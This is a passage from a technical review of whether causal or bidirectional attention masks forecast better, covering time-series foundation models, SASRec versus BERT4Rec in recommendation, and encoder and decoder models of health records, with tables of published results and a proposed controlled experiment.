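$N$ is the number of parameters in millions, $L$ the number of history steps and $H$ the horizon. With 2,048 steps of history, a model ten times as large has an error about 3% lower. For a model with 100 million parameters, doubling the history from 1,024 to 2,048 steps reduces the error by about the same amount, and beyond roughly 4,200 steps more history no longer helps on average. The errors of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on GIFT-Eval differ by about 1%, and giving one model a longer history can easily produce a gap of that size.

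Dai and colleagues also fitted the formula without any Toto 2.0 models and then predicted how that family's error changes with size. Averaged over horizons, the predictions were off by 1.1% and 1.5% at two lengths of history. But for individual combinations of model, history and horizon, the formula is off by about 10% on average. Errors that large could easily hide an effect of the mask, so the formula does not show that architecture is irrelevant.

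Recurrent models are further evidence that bidirectional attention isn't necessary for good forecasts. TiRex doesn't use attention and moves through the series only once, so it can't revise its representation of an earlier month. Yet it was close to TimesFM-2.5 on both benchmarks and slightly ahead of it in probabilistic forecasts on fev-bench. Liu and colleagues found that a version of FlowState, a state-space model, was smaller and more accurate than Moirai 2.0, though about three times slower.

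The designs may also complement each other. Khwaja and colleagues combined ten models, with weights that depend on features of each series, and this ensemble came first on GIFT-Eval. The five Toto 2.0 models together received 39% of the weight, and Chronos-2 received 32%. A forecaster who can run several models may gain more from combining an encoder with a decoder than from finding out which is better.

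### An experiment that would isolate the mask

None of these comparisons settles how much the mask itself matters in a large pretrained model. Shen and colleagues controlled most other factors, but only in small models that they trained separately on each dataset. The later studies used far more data but changed several things at once. An experiment that combines their strengths could run as follows:

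1. Build one transformer with fixed patches, explicit position labels and empty slots for the whole horizon, so that every version forecasts in one pass.
2. Scale each series by its history alone, hide only the end of the series, and compute the loss only there.
3. Train this model with a bidirectional mask, a causal mask and the mask of a prefix decoder. Give all three the same examples in the same order, and repeat each run from several random starting points.
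4. Repeat the comparison with different model sizes and amounts of data, and tune the learning rate separately for each mask.
5. Then let the causal version also compute losses at every earlier position, and compare it with the others at equal training computation.

Steps 1 to 4 would measure the effect of the mask when all versions learn from the same predictions, and the prefix decoder would separate the effect of rereading the history from that of linking the forecast slots. Step 5 would show whether the decoder's additional losses make up for any accuracy lost to the causal mask. The encoder could well forecast better than the decoder when both learn from the same predictions, but worse once the decoder trains with its additional losses.

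The researchers should report short and long horizons separately, because the decoder in Shen and colleagues' test did well on ETTm1 up to 192 steps but badly at 720. They should also compare the models task by task. The 95% confidence interval for Chronos-2's MASE skill on GIFT-Eval is wide, from 26.5% to 34.5%, mostly because some tasks are much harder than others, and that variation largely cancels when both models forecast the same series.

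A first comparison of the masks would take little compute. Khwaja and colleagues tuned Toto 2.0 on a model with 10 million parameters that trains in a few hours. Testing three masks with three amounts of data and five starting points would take 45 such runs. Their search varied how attention was normalised, where attention across series was placed and how long the hidden gaps were, but it kept attention along time causal.

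## Which design predicts the next event better in purchase and health records?

In purchase records, a causal model usually predicts the next item better than a bidirectional one when both train with the same loss function. A causal model also did better in the closest comparison on health records. But few studies have compared the two designs on the same patients, and none has changed only the attention mask.

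### What makes event records different

An event record is a list of dated entries from a fixed vocabulary, such as the products in a catalogue or the codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. A model forecasts the next event by giving every entry in the vocabulary a score or a probability. Because no entry lies halfway between a camera and a tripod, the model can't forecast the event as a quantity, as it would the single number at each step of a monthly sales series.

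Two neighbouring entries in a record may be a day or three years apart, and their position numbers don't show which. Many entries also share a date. *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* (Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone, whose visits average 11 entries each.

How developers turn such records into model inputs can by itself change the results. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, trained eight versions of one causal decoder on records from a children's hospital in Toronto and tested them on 74 prediction tasks. Storing a laboratory test and its result as one token worked better on 73 tasks than splitting them. Using the patient's age in days as the position number worked better on 71 tasks than inserting extra tokens for the gaps. All eight versions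 had the same mask and training objective. If an encoder and a decoder represent events or time differently, some of the difference in their scores may therefore come from those representations rather than from attention.

### How SASRec and BERT4Rec learn and predict

Online shops use a customer's history to recommend the next item. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced SASRec, a causal decoder for this task. Suppose a customer has bought a camera, a memory card, a tripod and a lens, in that order. In training, SASRec receives the first three items and predicts the item that follows each one: the memory card from the camera, the tripod from the first two items, and the lens from all three. To recommend a fifth item, SASRec processes all four purchases and uses the scores at the last position. It therefore predicts the next item from earlier ones both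 in training and in use.

In *BERT4Rec*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2019) replaced the causal mask with a bidirectional one. They argued that customers don't buy things in a strict order, so each item's representation should draw on the items on both sides of it. They trained the model with masked prediction, for example by hiding the memory card and having the model restore it from the camera, the tripod and the lens. To recommend a fifth item, the software adds a placeholder after the lens and reads the scores there. This makes BERT4Rec a history-only encoder, and its forecasts are as valid as SASRec's.

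*Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance* (2026) notes that the final position also differs between the two models, holding a real purchase in SASRec and an empty placeholder in BERT4Rec. Each layer adds its input to its output, so SASRec can carry that purchase straight through to the forecast, while BERT4Rec has to use attention to retrieve it. The last item is often the best clue to the next one, so this difference could affect accuracy even if both models had the same mask.

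### How often does filling gaps resemble forecasting?

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that restoring hidden items is a different task from predicting the next one. The size of the mismatch depends on the length of the history and on the share of items hidden. A hidden item poses a forecasting task only if every item after it is also hidden. If training hides each of $n$ items with probability $\rho$, the expected number of such items is $\rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^n$, or about $\rho/(1-\rho)$. The expected number of hidden items is $n\rho$, so the share that resembles forecasting is about

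$$\frac{\rho/(1-\rho)}{n\rho} = \frac{1}{n(1-\rho)}$$

Sun and colleagues hid 20% of the items in MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings with about 164 per user, and fewer than 1% of the hidden items had no visible item after them. They hid 60% of the items in Beauty, a set of Amazon reviews with about nine per user, and the share was about 28%. To make training more like forecasting, they also added training examples in which only the last item is hidden.

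They could have avoided the mismatch entirely by encoding each history separately up to every position, as ENTP does. They rejected this because it takes too much time and computation.

### Who won depended on the loss

In the original test, BERT4Rec outperformed SASRec on all four datasets. The main measure was NDCG@10, which is 1 if the item the customer chose ranks first, 0.63 if it ranks second, 0.29 if it ranks tenth, and 0 if it ranks lower. BERT4Rec's scores were higher than SASRec's by 14% on Beauty and the larger MovieLens dataset, MovieLens-20M, by 10% on MovieLens-1M, and by 5% on the video game dataset Steam.

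Sun and colleagues then tested whether the improvement came from bidirectional attention or from masked prediction. They trained a version of BERT4Rec that hides only one item at a time. It achieved 59% of the full improvement on Beauty and 73% on MovieLens-1M, which they took as evidence for bidirectional attention. But the two models also used different loss functions, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of bidirectional attention.

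Other researchers did not always get the same result. Petrov and Macdonald (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation*, collected 134 comparisons of BERT4Rec and SASRec from 40 peer-reviewed papers. BERT4Rec won 86, SASRec won 32, and 16 were ties. The outcome depended heavily on the dataset. BERT4Rec won seven of eight comparisons on Steam but none of five on a dataset of toys.

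Much of the inconsistency came from undertrained models. With its default settings, the original BERT4Rec code stopped training long before the model had finished learning, and Petrov and Macdonald needed up to 30 times as much training to reproduce the published scores. On MovieLens-1M, different BERT4Rec implementations with default settings had NDCG@10 scores from 0.055 to 0.156. Petrov and Macdonald concluded that BERT4Rec was the better model if trained for long enough.

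They had not changed SASRec's loss, however. At each position, the original SASRec compares the true next item with a single random item that the customer did not choose. BERT4Rec compares the true item with the whole catalogue. If $r_i$ is the model's score for item $i$, $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score into a probability, $+$ is the true item and $-$ is the random one, the losses at one position are

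$$L_{\text{SASRec}} = -\log \sigma(r_+) - \log\big(1-\sigma(r_-)\big), \qquad L_{\text{BERT4Rec}} = -\log \frac{e^{r_+}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

Suppose the true item and 100 others each score 5, and the random item scores −5. SASRec's loss is only 0.01 despite the tie. BERT4Rec's loss is about 4.6, so training continues to separate the tied items.

In *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss*, Klenitskiy and Vasilev (2023) trained SASRec with BERT4Rec's loss and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives NDCG@10 on five datasets. The scores are much lower than in the original test because the models ranked the true item against the whole catalogue instead of 100 sampled items.

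| Dataset | Average history | SASRec, original loss | BERT4Rec | SASRec, BERT4Rec's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 165 | 0.1341 | 0.1537 | 0.1821 |
| MovieLens-20M | 144 | 0.1067 | 0.1703 | 0.1833 |
| Steam | 12 | 0.0506 | 0.0662 | 0.0641 |
| Beauty | 9 | 0.0126 | 0.0187 | 0.0327 |
| Yelp | 16 | 0.0115 | 0.0223 | 0.0246 |

SASRec predicted less accurately than BERT4Rec on every dataset when trained with its original loss, but more accurately on all except Steam when trained with BERT4Rec's loss. BERT4Rec also took 1.5 to 7 times as long to train, partly because it computes losses only at hidden positions.

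The large gap on Beauty probably overstates SASRec's advantage. Klenitskiy and Vasilev hid 20% of the items on every dataset, but Sun and colleagues had found that 60% worked best on Beauty and 40% on Steam. The results on the two MovieLens datasets, where SASRec scored 18% and 8% higher than BERT4Rec, are more convincing because 20% was the best rate there.

Other settings, such as the length of the history the model sees, can matter just as much. When Klenitskiy and Vasilev cut the original SASRec's input on MovieLens-1M from the last 200 items to the last 50, its score fell from 0.1341 to 0.1135. Many earlier papers had used the 50-item limit.

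The 2023 test shows that the loss determined the results of the earlier comparisons. It does not show that a causal mask is better than a bidirectional one, because SASRec and BERT4Rec still differ in their training objective and in what the final position holds. With the same loss, GRU4Rec, a recurrent network that, like SASRec, predicts the next item at every step, scored slightly higher than BERT4Rec on both MovieLens datasets. GRU4Rec has no attention, so training on the next item may matter more than the mask.

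Later papers have adopted the corrected loss. *Revisiting Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation Beyond the LLM Paradigm* (2025) notes that replication studies attribute much of BERT4Rec's reported advantage to its training objective rather than to bidirectional attention alone. *Break the Optimization Barrier of LLM-Enhanced Recommenders* (2026) gives both models the same loss because their ranking is likely to change otherwise. *Cross-Representation Knowledge Transfer for Improved Sequential Recommendations* (2026) uses SASRec with this loss as its main encoder and credits it with state-of-the-art results on many datasets. Researchers have evidently accepted the 2023 result, but choosing a baseline because of it does not test it again.

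### Two ways to forecast from a health record

The first well-known transformers for health records were masked encoders. BEHRT learned from sequences of diagnoses together with the patient's age, and Med-BERT learned from the diagnoses of 28.5 million patients. To forecast with such a model, researchers cut each patient's record at an index date and fine-tune the model to predict whether the outcome followed. Each new outcome needs its own labelled examples and another round of fine-tuning.

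Causal models such as ETHOS and Delphi-2M can answer many questions without this step. *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (2024) describes ETHOS, which is based on the language model GPT-2 and learns to predict the next step, so it can continue a patient's record one entry at a time. To estimate the risk of readmission, ETHOS generates many possible futures and counts how many contain a readmission.

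Counting works poorly for rare events. If a patient's true risk is 1% and the software simulates 20 futures, there is an 82% chance that none contains the event, which makes the estimated risk zero. The smallest nonzero risk it can report is 5%. More simulations give better estimates but take more computation.

*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions directly instead of simulating futures. Its input is the patient's history followed by a time window, and its output is the probability that a given event occurs in that window. Its average AUROC was 14.3% higher than that of a simulating model on MIMIC-IV and 12.7% higher on the records of a large medical centre. The two performed about equally well on a third, smaller dataset. EveryQuery also needed about 580 times less computation per forecast, and its advantage was largest for rare outcomes.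 The simulating model used only 20 futures per patient, so more simulations might have narrowed the gap. Both models are causal decoders, so the improvement came from the training objective and how the model is queried, not from the mask.

Some developers reserve masked models for retrospective analysis. Fani, Al Attrach and colleagues (2025), in *Coefficient of Variation Masking*, describe their bidirectional model as a tool for studying completed hospital stays and filling in missing laboratory values, and contrast it with causal models used for prediction. Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, trained a masked model inspired by Delphi-2M on the diagnoses of 502,383 people. They used it to classify who had treatment-resistant depression, and its input included diagnoses made after the medication changes that define the condition. This is legitimate for retrospective classification,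 but the scores don't show how well the model would predict the condition in advance.

### Events with the same timestamp

A causal mask follows the order of entries in the input, which can differ from the order in which information became available. Suppose a physician diagnoses dementia and prescribes donepezil, a dementia drug, at the same visit, so both entries have the same date. The software has to put one of them first. If donepezil comes first, the mask allows a causal decoder to use it to predict the dementia code, but nobody could have made that forecast before the visit.

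To predict entry $i+1$, an ordinary causal mask permits the first set of positions below, while a forecast made before the visit may use only the second:

$$\{\,j : j \le i\,\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \{\,j : t_j < t_{i+1}\,\}$$

Here $t_j$ is the date of entry $j$. Blocking attention between entries with the same date does not fully prevent the leak. If entry $i$ is donepezil and entry $i+1$ is dementia, the model predicts dementia from position $i$, where it still has donepezil as input. Training therefore has to skip that prediction or make it from the last entry of an earlier visit. In a test, ending the record before the visit also prevents this leak for both encoders and decoders. Items from one shopping basket can cause the same problem in purchase records.

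Rajamohan and colleagues avoid the problem by predicting a whole visit at once. Their model is a decoder with a mask modified so that entries from the same visit can all attend to one another, but not to later visits. A separator token marks the end of each visit, and the output there gives a separate probability for each of 42,337 possible entries at the next visit. Donepezil and dementia are then both targets, and the model doesn't use one to predict the other.

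The separator also shows when the next visit takes place. This lets a user ask about a chosen future date, but it can make tests on old records too easy. A patient who returns after two days is probably in worse health than one who returns after six months, and a forecaster usually doesn't know the date of an unplanned visit in advance.

*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) uses a different mask for the same purpose. Its model predicts every measurement of a second visit in one pass. The mask lets each prediction use data from the first visit but not the other measurements from the second.

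These methods rely on correct dates. They can't detect when a diagnosis code that carries the admission date was actually assigned after discharge.

### Repeated diagnoses inflate the scores

A chronic disease usually appears in a patient's record repeatedly. Suppose a patient has ten visits and the dementia code appears at every visit from the fifth onwards. A program that copies each visit's diagnoses to the next would correctly predict five of the six dementia entries (83% recall) and make no false predictions (100% precision). But it would miss the first entry, which is the only one a physician would want predicted.

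To expose this, Rajamohan and colleagues measured the on-time rate, the share of correct predictions that come no later than the first recorded diagnosis. The copying program's rate is zero. They also changed the training loss so that repeated entries count less. An entry that has already appeared $c$ times in the patient's history gets the weight $\delta^c$, down to a set minimum. With $\delta = 0.5$, the first occurrence counts fully, the second counts half and the third a quarter.

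Reducing the weight of repeats made the model predict more new cases on time but lowered overall precision and recall, so choosing a model by those two metrics alone would have favored one that was worse at predicting new disease. The on-time rate was highest with $\delta = 0.25$ for dementia and with the strongest reduction tested for pancreatic cancer. The researchers chose $\delta = 0.5$ as a compromise.

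Repeats may be an even bigger problem in masked training. Suppose training hides 15% of entries and the dementia code appears six times. When one copy is hidden, the chance that the other five are hidden too is about 1 in 13,000, so the encoder can almost always restore the code by copying it. A decoder can copy five of the six codes, but it has to predict the first without an earlier copy. Antal and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only the first occurrence of each diagnosis.

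### Dementia and knee osteoarthritis

Rajamohan and colleagues compared their decoder with a masked encoder on four tasks that involved predicting a first diagnosis of dementia or knee osteoarthritis within two or five years. They fine-tuned the encoder for each disease and time span but did not train the 1.6-billion-parameter decoder for these tasks. They excluded patients who already had the disease or were diagnosed in the year after the forecast point, so the two-year tasks cover only diagnoses in the second year.

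AUPRC, the second measure in the table, averages precision over all thresholds. It depends heavily on how many of the patients with the highest predicted risk develop the disease. Higher is better for both measures.

| Task | AUROC, decoder | AUROC, encoder | AUPRC, decoder | AUPRC, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, 2 years | 0.814 | 0.731 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| Dementia, 5 years | 0.781 | 0.721 | 0.106 | 0.146 |
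| Knee osteoarthritis, 2 years | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| Knee osteoarthritis, 5 years | 0.693 | 0.717 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Rajamohan and colleagues conclude that their decoder matches the fine-tuned encoder and sometimes exceeds it. The AUROC results support this, since each model scored higher on two of the four tasks. But the encoder's AUPRC was higher on all four, by 14% to 38%. A clinic that could offer tests only to the patients at highest risk would probably find more cases with the encoder. The decoder would be more useful to a hospital that has no labelled examples or that has questions about hundreds of diseases.

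We can learn little about the effect of the mask from this comparison, because the two models also differ in their training objective and only the encoder had labelled examples. The confidence intervals for the encoder's AUROC are six to eleven times narrower than the decoder's, which may mean that the researchers calculated them on different samples or by different methods.

### Comparisons on the same patients

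Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) came closest to a matched comparison of the two designs in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, a benchmark from Columbia University. They trained six models from scratch on the records of Columbia's medical centre and again on MIMIC-IV. Two of these, CEHR-BERT and CEHR-GPT, use the same kinds of data, accept histories of the same length and have 114 and 119 million parameters respectively. CEHR-BERT is an encoder trained with masked prediction, and CEHR-GPT is a decoder trained with next-step prediction.

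The researchers kept each model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its outputs, using up to 100,000 labelled examples per task. They then ranked the six models and the best conventional method on each task. The table gives average ranks (lower is better). Discrimination measures how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. Calibration measures whether its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

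| Model | Training objective | Discrimination, Columbia | Discrimination, MIMIC-IV | Calibration, Columbia | Calibration, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | Time until each event | 1.79 | 1.33 | 4.71 | 4.67 |
| CEHR-GPT | Next-step prediction | 3.43 | 2.00 | 2.86 | 4.17 |
| CEHR-BERT | Masked prediction | 4.71 | 5.00 | 4.64 | 3.83 |

CEHR-GPT discriminated better than CEHR-BERT on both datasets. Both models got the same kind of classifier, so fine-tuning can't explain the difference. But the models differ in mask, objective and how they represent time, and Guo and colleagues found that the representation of time can affect nearly every task. The comparison uses average ranks, which don't show how large the differences were.

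MOTOR had the best discrimination. It also uses causal attention, but it learns to predict the time until each of about 8,000 medical codes appears. Its lead over CEHR-GPT suggests that the training objective matters even among causal models, though MOTOR also receives more kinds of data and a longer history.

Jeanselme and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the leading models on tasks where at least one had done worse than the conventional method. Fine-tuning did not consistently bring the models up to that method's level, and it made the forecasts worse for some rare conditions. Fine-tuning a whole model is therefore not always better than training a simple classifier on its outputs. Their test does not show how much a model gains from having labelled examples at all, which is how the two models in the dementia comparison differed.

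Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Are Joint-Embedding Predictive Objectives Effective for Longitudinal EHRs?*, kept the encoder fixed and changed only the training task. They compared ordinary masked prediction with three tasks in which the model predicts an internal representation of the missing events instead of the events themselves. Masked prediction was best on all four outcomes they tested. For death in intensive care, its AUROC was 0.774, compared with 0.757 for predicting the representation of the next 24 hours and 0.715 for predicting representations of hidden events within the record. Among the tasks that used representations, predicting the future therefore did better than filling gaps. The study did not include next-step prediction, so it doesn't show whether masked or next-step prediction is better.

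*Hypnos* (2026) reports very similar results for next-step and masked prediction on the same sleep recordings, after tuning how much of the input to mask. But these recordings are sampled at regular intervals, without the uneven gaps and events that share a date found in hospital records.

In *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction*, Chen, Pekis and Brown (2025) call a causal mask natural for predicting the next event, but they did not train a masked model on the same records to test this.

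To isolate the effect of the attention mask, researchers would have to train an encoder and a decoder to predict the same next events from the same prefixes of each history. This would take a lot of computation for long hospital records but not for many purchase records. In the Beauty dataset, the average history has only nine items. Encoding its nine prefixes separately takes 285 attention links, compared with 45 for a decoder's single pass. If both models used SASRec's training targets, BERT4Rec's loss and a placeholder at the end, only the mask could explain any difference in their scores.
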